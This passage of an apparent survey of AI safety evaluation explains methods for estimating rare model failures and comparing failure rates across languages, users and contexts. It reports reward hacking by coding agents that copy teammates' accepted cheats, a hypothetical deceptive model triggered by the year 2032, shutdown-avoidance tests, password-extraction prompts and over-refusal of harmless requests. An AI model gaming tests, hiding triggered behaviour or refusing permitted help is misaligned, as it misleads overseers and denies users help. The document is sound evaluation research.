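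Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested both approaches on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the input search often found nothing and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. They conclude that the choice of method should depend on how harmful an underestimate would be. An estimate of zero is especially misleading in a safety test because it looks like evidence of absence when the search may have failed.

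In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same work, Hilton (2025) gives an example of a failure that sampling would miss. A deceptive model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032, and no sample of prompts from 2025 would include that trigger.

### Arithmetic errors that cluster on a few values

Rare failures are easier to find if they have something in common. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, looked for such patterns in school arithmetic. ("Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy.) They changed the names and numbers in nine word problems to make about 100,000 variants of each, then tested three fairly small models on the variants.

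A model counted as failing a variant only if the most common of its several answers was wrong or tied with another answer. This voting removes most random slips, like System A's, so the experiment mainly measures failures on prompts that a model consistently gets wrong, like System B's.

The consistent failures clustered on a few values:

| Model and problem | Value with the most failures | Share of all failures | Share if failures were spread evenly |
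|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mixing sugar and water | One of 15 amounts of water | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, counting juggling balls | One of 31 fractions (2/7) | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, harvesting fruit | One of 9 field sizes (35) | 81% | 11% |

With 16 answers per vote, Gemini's failures were even more concentrated. The paper's figures imply that nearly all of them came from one multiplication, 35 × 43, which appears in one of every 540 variants. Gemini failed about half of the variants with that multiplication and almost none of the others, so its accuracy across all variants of the problem was still 99.9%.

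### The cross-entropy method step by step

Kim and colleagues used this clustering to measure failure rates with fewer prompts. Their technique, the cross-entropy method, dates from the 1990s and learns which slot values to try more often:

1. Give every value of a slot the same probability.
2. Draw a batch of prompts, run the model and keep the failures. Batches in the experiments ranged from 500 to 100,000 prompts.
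3. For each slot, calculate the share of failures that had each value. Weight each failure by its probability under the original even distribution divided by its probability under the current one, so that a value doesn't look worse just because the search has been trying it more often.
4. Move each value's probability a tenth of the way towards its share of the failures. If the batch had no failures, change nothing.
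5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten batches.
6. Blend the result with the original distribution, so that every prompt remains possible, and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

In the sugar problem, the troublesome amount of water starts with a probability of 6.7%. If that amount accounts for 86% of the weighted failures in every batch, its probability rises to 14.6% after the first batch and to about 58% after the tenth. Blending in 10% of the original distribution lowers it to 53%, eight times the starting value. Failures are then about seven times as common in the sample as at first. Each failure with that amount of water counts as one eighth of a failure, so the estimated failure rate remains correct on average.

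The effect multiplies when two slots matter at once. By the same arithmetic, Gemini's bad multiplication would go from one prompt in 540 to about 40% of the sample. This explains why the method helped most on Gemini's fruit problem, where it cut the number of prompts needed for an equally precise estimate by a factor of 156. Most of the other reductions were by factors of 1 to 17. On another problem, where Gemini's failures were more common and more widely spread, the method reduced the number of prompts by almost nothing.

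The estimates can distinguish between models that ordinary tests can't. On one problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen's failure rate was 0.0614%, about 2.4 times gpt-oss's rate of 0.0254%. On average, a test of 1,000 variants would produce less than one failure from either model. The models were not this accurate on every problem. Qwen failed more than 7% of the time on one about dice.

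If the early batches contain no failures, the method has nothing to learn from and becomes ordinary random sampling. For several combinations of model and problem with no failures, Kim and colleagues put the failure rate below about one in 190,000 with 99% confidence. But they calculated that bound by treating a million draws from stored answers as independent, although the answers came from only about 100,000 distinct prompts.

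All of this evidence is about arithmetic rather than dangerous behaviour. An arithmetic answer is right or wrong, but a judge has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and at failure rates this low, its false alarms could outnumber the real failures. The experiment also doesn't show that harmful replies cluster on features that anyone could turn into slots. Broadwater found, by repeating prompts, that safety failures can be concentrated in a few prompts, but those prompts may have nothing obvious in common. Finally, the experiment used voting, whereas a user normally gets one reply. Kim and colleagues expect their method to save less on single replies, whose failures are less consistent.

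### Forecasting the worst prompt from near misses

The cross-entropy method needs some failures to start from, but the method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from near misses. It measures the probability that each test prompt produces a failure, even if the prompt has so far received only safe replies. It then uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one among far more prompts.

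Their method first converts each failure probability, p, to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, so a straight line drawn through the scores can never lead to a probability above 100%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. In the one that Jones and colleagues assume, called Gumbel, the share of prompts above a given score shrinks by a constant factor each time the score rises by a fixed amount. The score that one prompt in n exceeds is then

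score(n) = A + B × ln(n)

where A and B are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score represents roughly the top one in 1,000 prompts and the tenth highest represents the top one in 100.

The table shows an imaginary forecast. To keep the arithmetic simple, it draws the line through two points instead of ten.

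| Rank of prompt | Failure probability | −ln p | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 6.91 | −1.93 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 4.61 | −1.53 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | 3.07 | −1.12 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 13% | 2.05 | −0.72 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 26% | 1.36 | −0.31 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score, which divides −ln p by 1.5. An evaluator who asked each of the 1,000 test prompts once would have a 99% chance of getting a safe reply to the worst one. But if users send 100,000 prompts of the same kind, the worst one is forecast to get an unsafe reply about one time in eight.

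The same line also gives forecasts of the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%, and of the chance of at least one failure when the system answers every prompt once. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models and the versions of them that existed before safety training. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the requests and compared these forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others.

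In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance that it would produce one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword within it. This avoided repeated sampling, but the result is a proxy for the real risk, because many other sentences would be just as harmful.

Forecasts of the worst prompt's failure probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 for tests of 100 prompts to about 20 for tests of 1,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so they were more often too high.

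Jones and colleagues compared their straight-line forecast with a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test using their mean and spread. The log-normal forecast was wrong by a factor of about 250 on average, and it was too low 72% of the time. The gap between the methods was much larger when they forecast the share of prompts above a given failure probability, where the straight-line forecast was wrong by a factor of about 6 on average and the log-normal one by a factor of about 4,500. The log-normal forecast depends mostly on typical prompts, which in these experiments were a very poor guide to the worst ones.

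In a smaller experiment that was closer to real conditions, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in each reply. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether its failure probability would exceed 50%.

The method also worked on risks such as a model seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it two-option questions about these risks. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. A developer would most need a forecast when no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. In those cases, the average error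 was 14 points, compared with 18 for the log-normal method.

These experiments extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. Going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the trend holds that far.

The forecasts also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. Even when the distribution stays the same, the test must be large enough to include the riskiest kinds of prompt.

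Systems A and B show why that matters. Every prompt has the same failure probability on System A, so the line is flat and the forecast of 0.2% is correct for any number of prompts. If a test misses System B's bad prompts, every failure probability it measures is zero, so the scores are minus infinity and no line can be fitted. A more realistic System B would have tiny failure probabilities on its other prompts. If the test missed the bad prompts, the line would describe only the others, and the forecast could be far too low.

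### Training models so that forecasts work better

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, identified three sources of error in these forecasts. Chance in the selection of test prompts usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true relationship is curved instead of straight, the forecast can err in either direction. If the test lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt that appears in deployment, the forecast is too low.

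Schwarzer and Niekum used real messages to chatbots that were labeled "toxic", and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had reported underestimates in only 34% of cases. One possible reason for the difference is that real messages are more varied than requests that a single model wrote from the same instructions.

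Another experiment used a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were strings of text that a computer had optimised to extract the password. If prompts are drawn independently, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these strings, while a deployment that receives 891 prompts has a 94% chance of encountering at least one.

If a model's behaviour on common prompts carries no information about the risk from a kind of prompt missing from the test, no forecaster can predict that risk. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model. They repeatedly split a large pool of prompts at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, fitted the line to the small set, and measured its distance from the highest scores in the large set. They then adjusted the model to reduce that distance.

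Training of this kind could improve the forecast by making the model more dangerous. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method blocks any adjustment aimed at raising a prompt's risk score.

On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, and so the typical error by a factor of about eight. Training the model only to leak less made leaks just as rare but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. The method had no advantage in a second setting, where an agent had to cross a grid and avoid rare traps. It reduced the squared error there by a factor of 14, compared with 15 for ordinary training to do the task well. When the researchers also corrected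 each forecast using past errors, the method regained its advantage, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for ordinary training.

In the password game, the main method lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. A developer who could achieve that reduction would hardly need a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a gentler version that changes the model as little as possible. It reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the password game and 3.2 on the toxic messages, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The gentler version is probably more useful to a developer who has already tested a model in other ways and doesn't want to invalidate those tests.

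A model could also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained one in none. They have not trained models above 8 billion parameters. The new test sets contained only kinds of prompt that also appeared in training, so the method gives no assurance about kinds that nobody thought to include.

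### RareTrap and subset simulation

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that requires only sending prompts and reading replies, and uses it to estimate how often models write far too much or repeat themselves endlessly. Both behaviours waste computing power, but neither is a severe harm.

RareTrap uses subset simulation, an engineering method that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. In one experiment, the event was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning effort. The search passed through three shorter lengths on the way:

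P(20,000 or more) = P(878 or more) × P(1,719 or more, given 878) × P(8,118 or more, given 1,719) × P(20,000 or more, given 8,118)

The first three probabilities on the right are 0.1 by design, and the last came out at 0.335. Their product is 0.000335, or about one prompt in 3,000.

To get these numbers, RareTrap first generates 1,000 random prompts and measures the length of the replies. The longest 10% of the replies had at least 878 tokens, so 878 became the first threshold. RareTrap then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts that produced those replies. It keeps a changed prompt only if the new reply also has at least 878 tokens, and otherwise keeps the old one. This continues until there are 1,000 prompts whose replies all meet the threshold. The longest 10% of those replies set the next threshold, 1,719, and the process repeats.

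The experiment used 3,700 prompts. Random sampling with that many prompts would find only one reply of 20,000 tokens on average, far too few for a precise estimate. Parulekar and Liu use the same idea of rising thresholds but apply it to a model's activations instead of its prompts.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached the 20,000-token limit on about 1.3% of prompts, and in nearly all of those cases it used every token on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Among the ten open-weight models, the rate of reaching the limit ranged from 0.13% to 100% on the same set of possible prompts.

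In each of four cases, Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times and compared the average with a direct estimate from random sampling. All four averages fell within the direct estimates' 95% confidence intervals. They did not check accuracy at much lower probabilities and make no claim about it.

#### Why the rates do not apply to real users

To make small changes to a prompt and track its probability, evaluators need an exact description of how prompts are generated. RareTrap generates each prompt from 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second model, called the surrogate. These strings are nothing like the messages people write. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, far more than would be expected for ordinary messages.

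The rates also depend heavily on the surrogate. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, but to 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Both figures may be correct, because they describe different sets of prompts. Eshra and colleagues say their results should be read as measurements under controlled conditions, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

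Such measurements can still be useful for comparing models, or one model before and after a fix, as long as the surrogate stays the same. Some comparisons may hold even when the surrogate changes. Eshra and colleagues tested two newer models, from Nvidia and Qwen, with two surrogates. With both surrogates, the Qwen model wrote overlong replies more often and the Nvidia model repeated itself more often. Two models are too few to show that rankings usually stay the same across surrogates.

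### Failing groups that these methods would miss

Each of the three methods gives the probability of failure on a particular set of prompts and relies on a different kind of regularity to estimate how often the rare failures occur.

| Method | Source of the prompts | What has to be true | What the estimate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | Templates with slots | Failures share slot values, and some appear early in the search | The failure rate across all variants of the template |
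| Straight-line forecast | A sample of the prompts expected in use | The highest scores continue in a straight line, and the sample includes the riskiest kinds of prompt | The worst prompts in a larger set from the same source |
| RareTrap | Random numbers turned into tokens | Mild cases of the behaviour lead towards severe ones | The failure rate on the artificial prompts |

The cross-entropy method would easily find System B's neglected language if the template had a slot for language. With 500 equally common languages, a first batch of 10,000 prompts would contain about 20 in that language, and all of them would fail. But if every template were in English, the method would report no failures however many prompts it used. It would also miss failures that depend on anything else the template keeps fixed, such as the wording around the slots or the earlier conversation.

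The straight-line forecast depends on whether the sample includes any prompts in the language. Since 0.2% of prompts are in it, a random test of 100 prompts has an 82% chance of including none, and a test of 1,000 has a 14% chance. One such prompt in the test makes a forecast unnecessary, because its failure probability is 100%. Without one, the results on the other prompts don't indicate that the failure exists.

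RareTrap would be very unlikely to assemble a coherent request in that language from 40 random tokens. It also needs intermediate cases to guide the search, such as replies that grow from 800 tokens to 8,000 and then to 20,000. System B is perfectly safe in every other language, so no prompt in those languages is closer to failure than another. To use RareTrap on dangerous behaviour, evaluators would need a measure of severity that rises gradually as prompts approach the failure.

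Hilton's model that waits for 2032 would be even harder to catch. A template would need a date slot that included 2032, a sample of today's prompts would contain no failures, and a search by small steps would have no partial failures to follow. Hilton argues that for such cases, methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than methods that use only its outputs. Activation-based estimates are one such method, but so far researchers have tested them only on very small models and single-token outputs.

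## Comparisons between known groups of prompts, users and contexts

These methods fail on System B's neglected language only while nobody thinks to test it. If evaluators can name a group in advance, such as Odia speakers or patients asking about their own medicine, they can send the same requests from that group and from others and compare the results. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have done this for languages, users and working conditions, and some found that a single average hid gaps of tens of percentage points.

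### The same prompts in different languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, used 500 prompts about caste, religion, health, politics and other sensitive subjects in South Asia. A quarter of the prompts were harmless. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 languages. Ten models answered all 6,000 versions, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal.

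Llama 3.3's replies were ambiguous 12% of the time overall but 35% of the time in Odia. For Cohere's Command A, the figures were 19% and 38%. Mistral 7B refused 62% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen 1.5's share of safe replies varied least across languages but averaged less than 5%, so a small gap between languages doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe.

In the study, a model's replies got the same label in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Full agreement can be rare even when most labels match, because one different label is enough to break it. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. Some of the disagreement is also harmless, because the judge's instructions allowed an appropriate refusal to count as either "safe" or "refusal".

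The judge was also less reliable in some languages. Its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.69 in Hindi to 0.57 in Nepali. In a sample of 400 replies, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe ones that the judge had labeled safe. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that two models refused a request about deceptive advertising in English but answered the Telugu version, one of them with step-by-step instructions. The automated judge accepted that answer because it ended with a short discussion of ethics.

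*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten African languages with English, using about 1,000 test prompts per language. Half of the prompts were harmful, and the other half were harmless requests about the same situations. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2,500 replies from each selected model on how well the replies handled the risk and how well they were written.

| Model | Safety score, English | Safety score, African languages | Writing score, African languages |
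|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B have similar scores in English and look fairly safe, but both lose more than 40 points in the African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna loses only about two, so a large drop isn't inevitable. The African-language scores are averages over ten languages, and the score for the worst language could be much lower.

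Many of the low scores came from replies that were too garbled to help anyone. Azime and colleagues gave these replies no credit for safety because the model had not identified the danger. A benchmark that counts only harmful content would score them as safe. That score may describe the current model fairly, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a successor with better Wolof or Igbo will do.

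The choice of judge can also remove the worst cases from an average. When Azime and colleagues tried Gemini 3.8 Flash as a judge, it returned no verdict on 5% of harmful prompts in English and 36% in African languages. Averaging only the replies it scored would have left out far more of the harmful prompts in the languages where models did worst.

### The same question from different users

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models leave out medical information that a person needs. One part presents the same clinical case either as a patient's question or as a doctor's request for advice. When the right step conflicted with models' safety training, answers to patients included it 13.1 percentage points less often than answers to doctors. In one example, a psychiatrist received a schedule for safely reducing a drug, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional.

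According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), this comparison covered 22 scenarios and five models. The paper points out that a patient who gets a generic referral can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to withhold it, or has had its answer filtered. The doctor's version shows that the model has the knowledge, which rules out only the first explanation. An ordinary safety score could easily miss the problem. In 87% of cases where a structured review found harm from an omission, the benchmark's main automated judge found none.

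In 2024, Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short biographies to test questions and found that three models were less accurate for users described as having less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. Users may also reveal who they are through dialect, without saying so. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared stated identities with dialects by giving two open-weight models 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia under six conditions, which produced more than 26,000 responses. Stating that the user was Black increased refusals, but writing the instruction in African American English or Singapore English reduced them to nearly zero.

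Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", which seems too strong. The task was to finish an encyclopaedia sentence, so fewer refusals were mostly an improvement, although the replies to dialect prompts were also more negative in tone. The experiment represented each dialect with a single instruction, repeated before every sentence. It is therefore stronger evidence about those two instructions than about dialects in general.

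The same reply can also be safe for some people and unsafe for others. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48 common questions about health and money. Another model rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for specific people whose profiles professionals had written. The average rating was about 5 ("safe") for the generic user and 5 or 6 for people with few vulnerabilities, but it fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for people with several, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

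Including as many as five facts about the user in the prompt did not fully close the gap. Kempermann and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not check the ratings against human experts, so the direction of the gap is more trustworthy than its size. Still, the result exposes a weakness in tests that vary only the prompt. If the evaluator scores every reply for an imaginary average user, grouping the prompts won't show which users are at risk.

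### The same agent in different company

The largest gap comes from an experiment on coding agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing mark by exploiting a flaw in the marking. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

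When agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of each teammate's earlier code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. All the agents used the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents for each figure in the table.

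| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's 44% is surprisingly high for agents that had seen no accepted cheats. The likely cause is the statement that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, that statement alone led 44% of lone agents to cheat. Two tests of "the same model without bad examples" can therefore differ by 37 points because of one statement that most evaluators would consider neutral.

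Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other details of the study also limit how far the finding extends. In simulated networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and about 80% of the agents in the study were GPT-5.6 Luna.

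The experiment is still a clear example of people relying on a test result in a context the test didn't measure. Suppose evaluators test Luna alone and report 7%. If one in ten agents in the deployed product sees an accepted cheat, and the others behave as they do alone, the overall rate will be about 16%, and the rate among the agents that see an accepted cheat will be 94%.

Differences between contexts can also cancel out. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent, for example by splitting a task into pieces. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models with and without three kinds of scaffold, on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across more than 60,000 scored replies, two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one point. The third, which divides a prompt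 among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

On the sycophancy test, however, that third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone who knew only the average effect would have been wrong about both models. Part of the explanation is that the scaffold often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. Gringras found that this change of format alone could shift scores by about 5 to 20 points.

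### Subject areas and test suites

Benchmarks divide their own prompts into groups, such as topics or types of harm. Azime and colleagues asked models to sort prompts into ten categories of harm and scored them with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Claude Opus 5 averaged 54% but reached 85% on intellectual property, while no model scored above 17% on ethical and moral risks.

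Uzunoğlu and colleagues express evenness across such groups as a single number. For each part of a benchmark, they compare the model's accuracy, a, with its overall average, μ:

K = exp(−((a − μ)/b)²)

K is 1 for a part that matches the average and close to 0 for a part far from it. The constant b depends on the typical spread between parts and is never less than 2 percentage points. They multiply each K by the part's share of the questions, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If p is the rescaled value for a part and k is the number of parts, then

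evenness = −(Σ p × ln p) / ln k

The result is 1 when every part counts equally and near 0 when a single part dominates.

Of the 19 benchmarks, those with lower average evenness also varied more in evenness from model to model (correlation −0.79). Larger models were more even in the Gemma and OLMo families but less even in the Llama and Qwen families. As two OLMo models trained, their evenness dipped and then rose steadily while their accuracy changed only slightly, so the average score did not show that their abilities were becoming more even.

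The measure is poor at detecting a single group on which a model fails. Suppose a benchmark has ten equal parts, and a model scores 90% on nine of them and zero on the tenth. K for the failed part is practically zero, the other nine share the total equally, and evenness is ln 9 / ln 10, or 0.95. Yet evenness is 0.22 for a model with the same accuracy on every part if one part contains 91% of the questions and the other nine contain 1% each. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present the measure as a supplement to results for each part, and these examples show why it can't replace them. They form the parts by clustering questions that a model treats alike, but the formula works equally well for groups chosen in advance.

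Different suites can use the same name for different groups. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* ran the same 13 models through five safety benchmarks. On average, 20% of the models' replies were scored unsafe on JailbreakBench, 57% on HarmEval and 97% on ForbiddenQuestions. Much of that range came from the scoring. With other benchmarks' scorers, the unsafe rate for replies to the ForbiddenQuestions prompts fell to between 12% and 45%.

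The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank across benchmarks, but the rank of one model trained for finance varied across nine of 13 positions. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. On privacy the correlation was 0.29, so a claim that a model is "safe on privacy" depends largely on which prompts and scoring rules the evaluators used.

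Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found an even larger contrast in an audit of 21 open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe replies to 30% of the toxic prompts in the OR-Bench suite. In ToxiGen, a suite of hateful statements about different groups of people, its rate was below 0.6% even for the group where it did worst. A model can therefore have a very low rate of unsafe replies even in its worst group if the suite contains none of the prompts that draw them.

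One response is to combine several benchmarks into a composite score. Gringras estimated how reliably such a composite would distinguish safer models from less safe ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Four benchmarks and six models were too few to show whether the composite was nearly useless or quite reliable.

### Stratified evaluation

To study small groups without distorting the overall average, survey researchers commonly divide the population into groups, or strata, sample at least a fixed number of people from each, and then weight the results by each group's share of the population. Evaluators can do the same with prompts.

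Suppose that 95% of a product's prompts are in English and 5% are in a less common language. Evaluators draw 500 prompts at random from each. The system fails once in English (0.2%) and 50 times in the other language (10%). The simple average over the 1,000 prompts is 5.1%, which describes no population that anyone cares about. Weighting gives

0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.69%

The weighted figure is the estimated failure rate over all use, and the worst-group score is a 10% failure rate. A report needs the weighted figure to predict the number of failures, and the worst-group score to show what speakers of the second language can expect.

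A random sample of 1,000 prompts would include only about 50 in the second language, so its estimate of that language's failure rate would typically be off by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for the stratified test. In this example, the stratified test also estimates the overall failure rate slightly more accurately, because it takes more prompts from the language where failures occur.

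Stratifying can also make the estimate of the overall failure rate less precise. If evaluators divide 520 prompts equally among 20 languages, and one language accounts for 80% of real use, only 26 prompts cover that 80%. When failure rates are similar across languages, the test estimates the overall rate about as precisely as 40 prompts sampled at random from real use would. Evaluators can avoid this by setting a minimum for each group and distributing the remaining prompts in proportion to use.

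Weights can also correct an unfair comparison between groups. Suppose that 80% of a benchmark's prompts about one religion are toxic, compared with 20% for another, and that a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones for both religions. Its raw refusal rates are 74% and 26%, which looks like strong bias. Giving toxic and harmless prompts equal weight makes both rates 50%. Al Hasan and Biswas make this kind of adjustment. In their data it changed refusal rates by at most about two percentage points for the models they highlight, so the differences between groups were mostly not caused by the mix of prompts.

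These comparisons require knowing what the groups are and how much of the system's use each one accounts for. Companies can measure how often people write in each language, but they may have no reliable way to tell how many users are seriously ill or how many agents will see a teammate cheat.

### False alarms in the worst group

The main objection to worst-group scores is that some group always comes last, even when all the groups are equally safe. Take 20 groups of 26 prompts and a system that fails 5% of the time in every group. The expected number of failures per group is 1.3. The chance that one particular group has four or more is 3.9%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does is

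1 − (1 − 0.039)^20 ≈ 55%

Four failures in 26 is a rate of 15%, three times the true rate. The same test would on average show about five groups with no failures. Readers could easily think of reasons why the system does perfectly in Tamil and poorly in Punjabi, even though it is equally good in both.

Fixing the groups in advance prevents part of this problem. If evaluators had a reason to worry about Punjabi and named it before the test, four failures there would be fairly good evidence, because the chance of seeing that many by luck is only 3.9%. If they named all 20 languages and then discussed the worst, the risk of a false alarm would still be 55%. But a fixed list stops evaluators from dividing the same results by topic, then by user, then by length until something looks alarming. With 60 independent groups instead of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 91%.

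Corrections for multiple comparisons reduce the risk of false alarms further but make real problems harder to find. With the Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, evaluators in this example would flag a group at six failures instead of four. The chance of any false alarm falls to about 3%, but a group with a true failure rate of 20%, four times that of the others, would reach six failures only 42% of the time.

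Vaid used Holm's method, which is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni's. It tests the strongest result against the full Bonferroni standard, the next strongest as if there were one fewer comparison, and so on until a result fails. Vaid also registered the groups, sample sizes and main comparisons before each experiment. No reasonable correction would change the conclusion when gaps are as large as 4% against 94%, but many real differences between languages are much smaller.

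Fresh samples are often the best remedy. Evaluators can use the first round only to find the worst group, then run 200 new prompts in that group. They should expect about 10 failures, give or take three, if the group's true failure rate is 5%, and about 40, give or take six, if it is 20%, so the two cases are easy to distinguish. This takes far fewer prompts than running 200 more in every group. The new prompts have to differ from the 26 old ones in substance, not just in wording.

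### Multilevel models

A multilevel model takes a different approach. Instead of treating each group as a separate experiment, it assumes that the groups' true failure rates vary around a common average, and it uses the results from all groups to improve the estimate for each one. A simple version is

estimate = (failures + s × m) / (n + s)

where n is the number of prompts in the group and m is the average failure rate across groups. The number s is large when groups are similar and small when they differ widely. In effect, the model adds s imaginary prompts that fail at the average rate, so a group with few real prompts moves a long way towards the average and a group with many hardly moves.

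Suppose 19 groups have a true failure rate of 5% and one has a true failure rate of 20%. The average is then 5.75%, and the spread between groups corresponds to an s of about 50. The table shows what happens to three possible results from 26 prompts.

| Group | Failures | Raw failure rate | Multilevel estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group with good luck | 0 | 0% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary group with bad luck | 4 | 15.4% | 9.0% |
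| Group that truly fails 20% of the time | 5 | 19.2% | 10.4% |

The model improves the estimates for the two ordinary groups, so the lucky one no longer looks perfect and most of the false alarm about the unlucky one is gone. But its estimate for the group that is really bad is about half the true failure rate. Fixing that requires more data rather than a better formula. With 520 prompts in that group instead of 26, the estimate would typically be close to 19%.

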